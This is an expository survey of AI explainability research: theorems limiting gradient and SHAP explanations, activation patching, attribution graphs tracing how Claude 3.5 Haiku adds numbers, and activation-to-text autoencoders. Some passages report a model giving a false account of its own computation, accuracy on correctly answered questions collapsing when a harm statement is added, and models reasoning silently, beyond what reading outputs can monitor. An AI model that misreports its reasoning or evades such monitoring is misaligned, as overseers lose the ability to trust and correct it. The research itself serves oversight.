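The testing theorem starts from a particular question about the model. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation supports any conclusion at all about the model's other predictions. Their definition, in the November 2026 version of the paper, starts with the set *F* of functions that the user considers possible. The prediction at *x*₀ leaves a subset, *F*_predict, and the explanation leaves a subset of that, *F*_explain. Now draw a random sample *S* of other inputs. The explanation is informative if

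Pr(*F*_explain allows fewer patterns of outputs on *S* than *F*_predict) > 0

for large enough samples. If the explanation is uninformative, every pattern of outputs that was possible before the user read it is still possible afterwards.

Ruling out some functions isn't enough to prove how a model behaves. A decision tree's output is constant in patches, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero at *x*₀ rules out trees with a cut exactly there, but not trees with a cut slightly to one side, which can produce the same outputs on the sample.

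What a user can infer about a function depends on both the explanation and what the user already knows. Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.25 at the input (1,1) fit both the equal-inputs function and the average of A and B. But if the user knows that the output is always 0 or 1, only the equal-inputs function fits, out of the 16 such functions of two binary features.

Gradients show the difficulty most clearly. Compare two functions:

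- *f*(*x*) = *x*
- *g*(*x*) = *x* − 0.002 sin(1000*x*)

*f* and *g* never differ by more than 0.002. If they were loan scores, they could disagree only about applicants within 0.002 of the cut-off, and an accuracy test would hardly distinguish them. Yet at zero the gradient of *f* is 1, and the gradient of *g* is 1 − 2cos(0), or −1. An applicant who trusted the gradient of *g* would try to lower *x* to raise the score, but any sizeable reduction in *x* lowers it. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that gradients are uninformative for functions that stay within any fixed small distance of a linear function.

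This ripple hardly affects the Integrated Gradients score, because with a single feature the score is the change in output from the baseline. Unlike the gradient, which can depend on a ripple too small to matter, a complete score can depend on outputs for inputs too far from the one being explained to matter.

The results follow the same pattern for all four kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation here means a changed input that gets the other decision, as in "you would have been approved with an income of 40,000".

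| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with bounded slopes | Functions with bounded slopes and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
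| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The negative proofs all change the model where there are no sampled inputs. For a gradient, the proof takes any function that fits the prediction and changes its slope in a tiny region around *x*₀ that contains none of the sample. Shapley values also depend on outputs far from *x*₀, but only on the average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with *x*₀. With continuous features, a random sample almost never includes such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore fit any outputs on the sample, keep the outputs that determine the Shapley values, and correct the average in a region that contains neither set of inputs.

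A tree of depth *K* has at most 2*ᴷ* end regions, so a large sample can occupy all of them. Perfect anchors and closest counterfactuals are informative even without such a limit, because each guarantees the same decision throughout a region. In practice, though, the software looks for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the closest.

Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative for these rich classes, so is any finite number of explanations, because each can be satisfied by adjusting another tiny part of the function. For anchors, the proof requires that they don't overlap.

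Being informative is a low bar, however. Restricting the model's outputs in a minute region is enough to pass, so the positive results do not show that an applicant learns anything useful. Curvature makes this concrete. If the gradient changes by at most *β* per unit of distance, then for a step *t*

|*f*(*x*₀ + *t*) − *f*(*x*₀) − ∇*f*(*x*₀)·*t*| ≤ *β*‖*t*‖²/2

With one feature and a slope of 1, the output is certain to rise for any step shorter than 2/*β*, which is 4 if *β* is 0.5. The function *g* has curvature of up to 2,000, so its gradient of −1 reliably gives the direction of change only for steps shorter than 0.001. Both gradients count as informative once the user knows *β*, but only the first is reliable over steps large enough to help an applicant.

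### Rankings across equally good models

A separate impossibility result is about choosing among models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance and define three properties:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
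- A complete ranking decides every pair, which has nothing to do with scores adding up.

Caraker and colleagues prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated enough for different training runs to rank them in opposite orders. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, and one model relies more on income while an equally good one relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is wrong about one of the models. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over many models restores stability, but features with equal average importance then tie.

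An applicant refused by a particular model does not need a feature ranking that stays the same across training runs. The ranking can be faithful and complete for that model even if another run would have produced a different one. Instability matters more when a lender presents the ranking as a finding about what predicts default, since retraining with a new random seed could reverse it.

### How much this says about a particular network

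The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues and of Günther and colleagues show that a class contains models for which the user's conclusion would be wrong, but not that training produces such models. Nobody would deliberately train *g*, and a network that learned from loan records may be much smoother than its architecture allows. A user with good reason to think so can treat the gradient as evidence, though it rules nothing out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave this probabilistic version of the question to future work.

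Smoothness is not a safe assumption, though. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did badly in the experiments on eight datasets, which used ordinary trained networks. The grainy gradient maps of image classifiers also suggest that real networks have many small ripples. Günther and colleagues point out that networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to their inputs often have more readable gradients. This fits their theorem, since such training discourages ripples.

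The definition also depends on who receives the explanation. For a developer who holds the weights, *F* contains a single function, and no explanation can narrow it further. An attribution only saves the developer effort. An applicant who knows only that the lender uses "a neural network" is much closer to the situation in the theorems.

Language models are further from the cases covered by the proofs. Günther and colleagues restrict their results to tabular data and leave text to future work. Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous features and expect their proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. That excludes features with only two values, such as whether a sentence is present or absent. Gradients may well reveal even less about a model's behaviour on text. A language model converts each word into a vector before processing it, and the gradient describes what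 would happen if that vector moved slightly. Almost none of the nearby vectors correspond to a word, so two models could give the same answer to every possible prompt and still have opposite gradients.

Attributions can still be useful for finding leads. LIME's high score for the word "Posting" was one such lead, and a count of the training examples confirmed it. The theorems show that the score itself cannot serve as confirmation.

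### What someone would have to certify

Günther and colleagues propose reporting two more numbers with a gradient, a radius *r* and a bound *β* on how fast the gradient changes between any two inputs within that radius. They prove that the three together are informative even for the class of all functions with bounded, continuous gradients, for which the gradient alone is not. Bounding the slope without bounding how fast it changes would not be enough. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly note that bounding the slope doesn't overcome the limits of complete and linear methods.

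ReLU networks need a slightly different certificate, such as a guaranteed range for the gradient, because no finite *β* covers the jumps in their gradients. If the gradient for income lies between 0.2 and 0.5 throughout a box around the applicant, then raising income by one unit within the box increases the output by between 0.2 and 0.5.

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, developed a way to compute such ranges. They replace each input value with an interval and carry the intervals forward through the network and back through the gradient calculation. This takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network, and the resulting range is certain to contain every gradient in the box. However, it can be much wider than the true range, in which case it proves little. Wicker and colleagues therefore also trained networks to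 have narrow ranges, and obtained certificates on six datasets, from financial tables to medical images. On a toy problem, the strictest setting produced a linear classifier. This gives some support to the conjecture of Günther and colleagues that a function has useful local explanations everywhere only if it is already simple.

Perfect anchors and closest counterfactuals need a proof that the decision stays the same throughout a region, which neural network verifiers try to provide. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes how a verifier computes a lower bound on how far the winning label's score is above the others. If the bound is positive for every allowed change, the decision cannot flip. Otherwise the verifier may find an input that flips it, or return no verdict. One would certify an anchor by fixing the features in its rule and letting the others vary over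 their whole range, and certify a counterfactual as the closest by ruling out a flip at any shorter distance.

The conditions that Günther and colleagues prove for Shapley values apply to trees and similar piecewise constant functions, not to neural networks. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a more general result on the narrower question of whether a model uses a feature at all. A feature can have a Shapley value of zero for every realistic input even though the model's output depends on that feature, because the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs can cancel the effect. But if the value is zero for every combination of the values that the features take individually, including unrealistic combinations, the model ignores the feature on all those combinations.

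Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values. If the average size of a feature's values is then small, removing the feature has little effect on the predictions overall. But the average can also be small when a feature decides only a few cases, so a cue that changes 4% of loan decisions could easily look negligible.

Certificates for small regions would not expose that cue either, because adding a sentence about religion changes several words at once and moves the application far outside any small box around the original. A certified gradient could be correct for every input in the box and still give no information about the application with the added sentence.

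## Tracing the computation inside the network

An attribution score, certified or not, relates a model's output to its input and leaves out every step in between. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those steps from the network's weights and activations. Researchers usually work in four stages:

1. Divide the activations into units that each seem to have one job.
2. Propose a circuit of these units that would produce the behaviour.
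3. Change some of the units while the network is running.
4. Compare the new output with the one the proposed circuit predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out the state. The researchers found units for Texas on a path between the units for Dallas and the units that promote the word "Austin". If the model relies on that path, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. When they suppressed the Texas units and switched on the units for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both routes at once.

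### Neurons, directions and sparse features

The obvious unit to study is a single neuron, which contributes one number to a layer's activation. But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and therefore spread each concept across many neurons.

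If that is right, a better unit is a direction in activation space, which is a list of weights *u* such that the weighted sum *u·h* measures how strongly the activation *h* represents some concept. Karvonen and Marks used such directions for race and gender, but finding a direction by comparing two groups works only for concepts somebody has thought to look for.

Sparse features are directions that researchers find without naming them first. They train a second network to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions *d*, using only a few at a time:

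*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

For any one input, nearly all the strengths *a* are zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and label it, for example as "Texas". A feature can therefore represent a cue that nobody has named yet, although someone still has to work out what that cue is.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks this detour is mostly unnecessary, a view presented as a working hypothesis in an October 2026 essay. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately), and only 2–4% remained unexplained. These percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. If the hypothesis is correct, researchers could study networks directly, without the errors of a second network.

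### Patching activations

The basic experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves the activations of some units, then runs it on another input and overwrites the same units with the saved values. The rest of the computation proceeds normally. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, write the result as

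*f*(*x*[*S* ← *h̃*])

where *x* is the input, *S* is the set of overwritten units and *h̃* holds the replacement values.

The network that detects equal inputs by measuring their difference is small enough to patch by hand. Its units are *h*₁ = ReLU(A − B) and *h*₂ = ReLU(B − A), and it outputs 1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂. For the input (1,0), *h*₁ is 1, *h*₂ is 0 and the output is 0. For (1,1), both units are 0 and the output is 1. Copying *h*₁ from the second run into the first raises the output from 0 to 1, while copying *h*₂ changes nothing, so *h*₁ accounts for the whole difference in output. But a researcher who tested only this pair would leave *h*₂ out of the circuit, which would then output 1 for (0,1) instead of 0.

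For larger networks, researchers need a score *M* for the behaviour. For a loan decision, this could be the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "refuse". Three common measures, each averaged over many inputs, are:

- **Recovery:** (*M* after patching − *M* before) / (*M* on the input that supplied the values − *M* before)
- **Necessity:** 1 − *M* with the circuit overwritten / *M* of the intact model
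- **Sufficiency:** *M* with everything except the circuit overwritten / *M* of the intact model

Suppose *M* averages 4 for the intact model, 1 when a researcher overwrites the circuit, and 3.2 when they overwrite everything else. The necessity is then 0.75 and the sufficiency 0.8, so the circuit leaves out about a fifth of the behaviour. A circuit that contained the whole network would score 1 on both measures, so the scores mean little without the circuit's size. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the circuit's scores with those of an equal number of randomly chosen units.

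High scores on both measures are hard to achieve because networks often have several routes to the same output. If a backup route takes over completely when the main route is deleted, *M* doesn't change, and the main route scores zero on necessity even though the network was using it. Averages can hide rare effects here too, so Barez and colleagues also suggest reporting the share of inputs on which changing the circuit has a meaningful effect.

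### A readable substitute

The capital-city circuit came from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on the way to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one. A language model alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The researchers train a substitute for the MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at layer *l* read the model's activation *x*ₗ, and its estimate *ŷ*ₗ of the MLP's output adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

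*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ*x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*a*ₗ

JumpReLU returns its input if the input is above a threshold and zero otherwise. *E* and *D* are learned weights. Training penalises both the squared difference between *ŷ*ₗ and the true output and having many active features.

The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at any one token, and its reconstruction error is still about 22%. To test whether such errors matter, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with a substitute. The most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases, which is far better than chance. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, a substitute that predicts a different token in half of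 the tested cases cannot by itself explain the original model's predictions.

The researchers therefore correct the substitute for each prompt. They add an error term wherever its output differs from the true one, and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute then matches every activation and the final output exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is no evidence that the substitute uses the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which agrees with the curve at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

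With attention fixed, features affect one another linearly. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the value *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the strength of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight between them. The total input to *t* is the sum of its incoming edges. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Removing the least influential nodes typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

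Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started at error nodes. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly explained paths, was 0.80. At worst, error terms hide everything of interest, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. An unnamed cue that the dictionary does not represent would be hidden in the error terms in the same way.

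Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether changes to the substitute have the same effects as changes to the original. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature from the original model. One layer after a change, the two models' activations shifted in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical). The discrepancies grew over later layers and were largest in the sizes of the effects. The graphs are therefore fairly reliable for short steps but much less reliable for long chains.

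### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of these methods because researchers can check every feature on the whole problem. Ameisen and colleagues recorded the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and traced the sum 36 + 59 in detail. They found two main routes working in parallel:

- Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5".
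- Features for "near 36" and "near 60" activate a feature for that pair of sizes, which activates "the sum is near 92".

It takes both routes to determine the answer. For example, if "near 92" means from 88 to 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

The features for digit pairs work like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for the model to need them. Suppose a unit receives *p*(*a*) from the first number and *q*(*b*) from the second, and is active when *p*(*a*) + *q*(*b*) is positive. To detect "the sum is 5" in one step, it would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. However,

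[*p*(1) + *q*(4)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(3)] = [*p*(1) + *q*(3)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right is too. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that responds to particular pairs.

The researchers then intervened on the original model. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the pathway for the last digit broke down, the estimate near 92 mostly remained, and the model answered 98, which is what the sum would be if both numbers ended in 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Lindsey and colleagues also found the digit-pair feature active outside arithmetic problems, in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where predicting the year 1995 in effect required adding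 36 to 1959. When they swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

Finally, they asked the model for the sum and then asked how it got the answer. It described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But a new graph for this conversation traced 95 to the same features as before, which compute the sum by a different method.

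### How strong the evidence is

The model's explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the last digits separately. But the graph contradicts the claims that it carried a 1 and that it added the tens after the ones. The explanation is therefore behaviourally faithful for correct sums but not fully mechanistically faithful.

The answer 98 fits both methods, because carrying would also give 98 if both numbers ended in 9. The better evidence against the school method is that the estimate near 92 remained when the researchers disrupted the last digits. In the school method, the tens depend on whether the ones produced a carry, and there is no running estimate of the total. But the technique holds part of the network fixed during the intervention, which weakens this evidence because features in that part are certain to respond as the graph's direct edges predict. Lindsey and colleagues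 therefore regard effects on the final output as the most important check, and here the final output fits both methods.

The researchers also usually try an intervention at several layers and use the layer where it has the largest effect. Eftekharizadeh argues that choosing a layer because an intervention works there, and then reporting that it works, is a search for a favourable result. The remedy is to choose the layer by some other criterion before looking at outcomes.

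Studies of other models make the parallel routes more credible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, including one that tracks the last digit of the sum and another that tracks the tens. That result doesn't depend on a cross-layer transcoder.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods, also provides some direct evidence against carrying. It describes a search for a variable that records whether a sum has a carry. The researchers first copied activations between pairs of sums, one with a carry and one without, and the middle layers seemed to contain such a variable. But in those pairs, the tens digit of the answer always changed along with the carry. For example, 36 + 59 has a carry and 31 + 52 does not, but their answers, 95 and 83, also have different tens digits. When the researchers used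 random pairs, in which the carry and the answer were independent, the supposed carry variable failed completely.

There is good evidence that the model uses parallel routes, but weaker evidence that it never carries a digit, because the graph could omit a step that is contained in an error term or an untraced attention pattern.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add separately, through whatever adjustments to its weights made its answers more accurate. This is plausible, but they traced only the computation behind "95", not the one behind the explanation. To show that the explanation didn't use the addition features, they would need to change those features and check whether the explanation changed.

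The case shows that a model can give a fluent, conventional and false account of its own steps even when there is no reason for deception. It does not show how often this happens. Arithmetic also makes such an account unusually easy to produce, because schoolbooks explain the standard method. The case is also one of the method's successes, and the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

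### Choosing between two answers

Choices between fixed options are harder to explain with attribution graphs than addition is, because they often depend on attention. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature was active on the token after "B". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the model attended, and the graph takes attention as given. A loan decision may well work the same way, with the model attending to whatever it has already marked as a reason to refuse.

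Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced such a case by examining attention directly. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement implying that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that features for harm and features for refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering 87% of the lost accuracy.

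Anthropic's team asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Still, the evidence is close to what an auditor of a classifier would want. A known cue changed the decision, the researchers identified a route from the cue to the answer, and blocking that route removed most of the effect. But the researchers chose the cue and knew the correct answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown cue in loan decisions would have neither advantage.

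### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the same tests. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions of a few binary inputs and enumerated every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that several algorithms fitted the same network and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

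Some of this is harmless. Suppose a network combines the two earlier equal-inputs networks, one that measures the difference between A and B and one that detects matches. It adds their outputs and classifies the inputs as equal if the total is above ½. The total is 2 for equal inputs and 0 for unequal ones. Removing either half changes these totals to 1 and 0, so all four decisions stay the same. Each half is therefore a sufficient circuit, and a researcher who stopped at the first would report a real mechanism but miss the other. The solution is to keep looking, but a network with *n* units has 2ⁿ possible circuits, too many to check in a large network.

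It is more troubling when two accounts divide up the same computation differently. To explain addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark described numbers as positions on several clocks, such as one that repeats every 10 and another every 100. The model would add by turning each clock and combining the readings. Ameisen and colleagues see their own addition features as rough and precise versions of the same method, but admit that theirs may not be the simplest way to divide it. The choice of substitute also affects the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a substitute with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into the first layer. If Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across the original model's layers, as the longer graph suggests, the shorter graph is easier to read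 but less faithful.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. For a particular decision, this works as long as the rival circuits give the same answer on the point in dispute. Two accounts of how a model adds may differ on whether it uses a clock or a lookup table, but both may show that nothing was carried. If one circuit for a loan refusal contained a path from religion to the decision and an equally good circuit did not, the applicant would not know whether religion played a part until someone found an intervention on which the two circuits differed.

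### Mappings that do the work themselves

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, a researcher has to say which part of the activations stands for each variable in the algorithm. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task they used: finishing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The mappings still passed the patching test 100% of the time.

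A powerful enough mapping can perform the computation itself. Suppose an activation contains only the two numbers 36 and 59. A complicated mapping could compute the carry from them, and a researcher could then label the result "the model's carry variable". The patching test would succeed because the mapping computes the carry, even though the model does not.

Most researchers respond by allowing only linear mappings, which are weighted sums of the activations. This is convenient, but it also has a basis in how networks compute. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can readily use any variable that a weighted sum can recover. However, these researchers are assuming that networks store the important variables in this form, and they may miss any that are stored in other ways.

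Running the same search on a network with random weights or scrambled labels is more persuasive than applying a general rule. If the search succeeds there too, the match with the real network is not evidence. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled cue directions served the same purpose. This objection applies less to attribution graphs, because each transcoder feature is a weighted sum followed by a threshold and the researchers don't pick an algorithm in advance. Their weakness is that the transcoders may be a poor substitute for the parts of the network they replace.

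### What replaces a deleted unit

No one can remove a unit's activation without putting some other number in its place. Common choices are zero, the unit's average value, and its value on some other input. The choice can determine the result, as the network 1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂ shows. It outputs 1 for equal inputs, and its only two units are *h*₁ and *h*₂. If a researcher overwrites both when the inputs are equal, the scores are:

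| Replacement for both units | Output | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the four possible inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Values from an unequal pair | 0 | 1 |

The units are entirely unnecessary, half necessary or fully necessary, depending on what replaces their activations. Zeros change nothing because the units are already inactive when the inputs are equal, and that inactivity produces the answer. Real models have similar mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "can't answer" are active by default and that features for familiar names suppress them, so the model answers a question partly because the "can't answer" features are off. Attribution graphs show only active features by default, so they would miss this.

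The usual reply is that each replacement measures a different effect. Setting a unit to zero shows the effect of turning it off, using its average shows what happens when it carries no information about this input, and using its value from another input shows what would happen if it had responded to that input instead. None of the scores in the table is wrong. Values from an otherwise identical approved application seem the most relevant for explaining why an application was refused rather than approved. But this brings back the problem of choosing the comparison. The false carry variable came from comparison inputs that differed in two things at once. A necessity score is therefore hard to interpret without its replacement values and comparison inputs, as an attribution is without its baseline.

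### From complete accounts to practical tools

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still find no standard way to evaluate mechanistic claims. Researchers often report their best examples and leave out failures, and many do not compare their results with random units or simpler methods. Barez and colleagues propose judging a method by five criteria: whether its scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether the findings survive a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt, whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the result.

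Automation could make circuits easier to trace, but it does not yet guarantee useful explanations. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a test in which language models grouped and named the features in graphs for about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the other names referred to a token in the prompt or to the model being about to write a number. Yet in a check on 20 of the graphs, the groups did well on the standard automated tests of quality. Good scores were therefore possible without a description of the arithmetic mechanism, even on a task where people already know roughly what the circuit does.

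Two of the leading teams no longer have a full account of a network as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model never puts into words.

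Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems in future, which makes it more urgent to find ways of inspecting the computation itself. Translating activations into text, as natural language autoencoders do, has proved easier than tracing circuits, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though not as a main safeguard.

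This change of priorities reflects how much work each circuit takes to trace and how much of the computation it still leaves out. It is not evidence against the circuits already traced. Lindsey notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on identifying which factors in the context drove a model's decision. A partial circuit can sometimes reveal these factors, as it did for the statements about harmful intent, without explaining the rest of the computation.

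## Turning internal states into sentences

Tracing a circuit can take a lot of work for a single prompt. An activation verbalizer is a shortcut that describes a model's activation in words. Training one is difficult because nobody has a list of correct descriptions. Researchers have worked around this either by treating the outputs of other interpretability tools as correct, or by rewarding a description when another model can rebuild the activation from it.

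### Learning from other tools

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to answer three types of question about a target model:

- Which inputs activate a given direction in its activations? An answer might be "city names".
- If activations from another input overwrite some of its own, does its output change, and to what?
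- If someone removes a hint from the prompt, does its answer change, and to what?

The researchers got the training answers from existing methods. For directions, they used a public collection of automatically written labels for sparse features. For the other two questions, they patched the activations or removed the hint and recorded what happened. The explainer receives a direction or activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and learns to write the corresponding answer while the target stays fixed.

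The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. For features held out of training, a judge model scored how closely each description matched the public label. Whole activations have no labels, so another model used the description to predict where in a text the direction would be active. The score is the correlation between that prediction and the true pattern. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

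| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations | Similarity to the target's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | identical |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | |

The target model explained itself better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger 70B Llama explained it. Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same architecture and very similar training, did about as well as the target. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. The 70B model's results also support this. Its activations are longer, so it needs a map from the target's activations to its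 own. When the researchers trained that map beforehand to align the two models, the 70B model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. A developer could therefore use any close relative of a model to explain it.

The patching results also suggest that the explainers rely on more than the activation. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome 64.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54.1%. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B without the activation, it still scored 59.9%, so it could predict most outcomes from the sentence and the location of the patch.

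The question about hints is the most relevant to unmentioned cues. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers changed. After training, its prediction was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o predicted Llama's response to hints as well as Llama did. However, all of Qwen's hints had the same form, "Hint: The answer is B", so the result does not show that a model would report a cue unlike those in its training.

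An explainer trained this way can also learn the mistakes in its training labels. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, and in 43.5% of them the public label was itself wrong or vague. Sometimes the explainer's description was better than the public label. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but its public label was about computational and algorithmic terms. The explainer described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. Training on thousands of examples can smooth out scattered errors like this one, but not consistent ones. If a labelling tool always described features for race as features for neighbourhood, the explainer would learn to do the same and the judge would mark it correct.

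### Rebuilding an activation from its description

The natural language autoencoder, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, needs no labels from other tools. It consists of two models adapted from the target. The verbalizer writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and the reconstructor produces an estimate *R*(*z*) of the activation from the description alone. Training aims to make the average squared error, ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², as small as possible. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

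FVE = 1 − average ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² / average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing *h̄* gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises short texts, under instructions to imagine what a language model would be using to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
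2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those with the lowest reconstruction error. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its original way of writing.

The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstruction error can be low even when a description is false or unreadable. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

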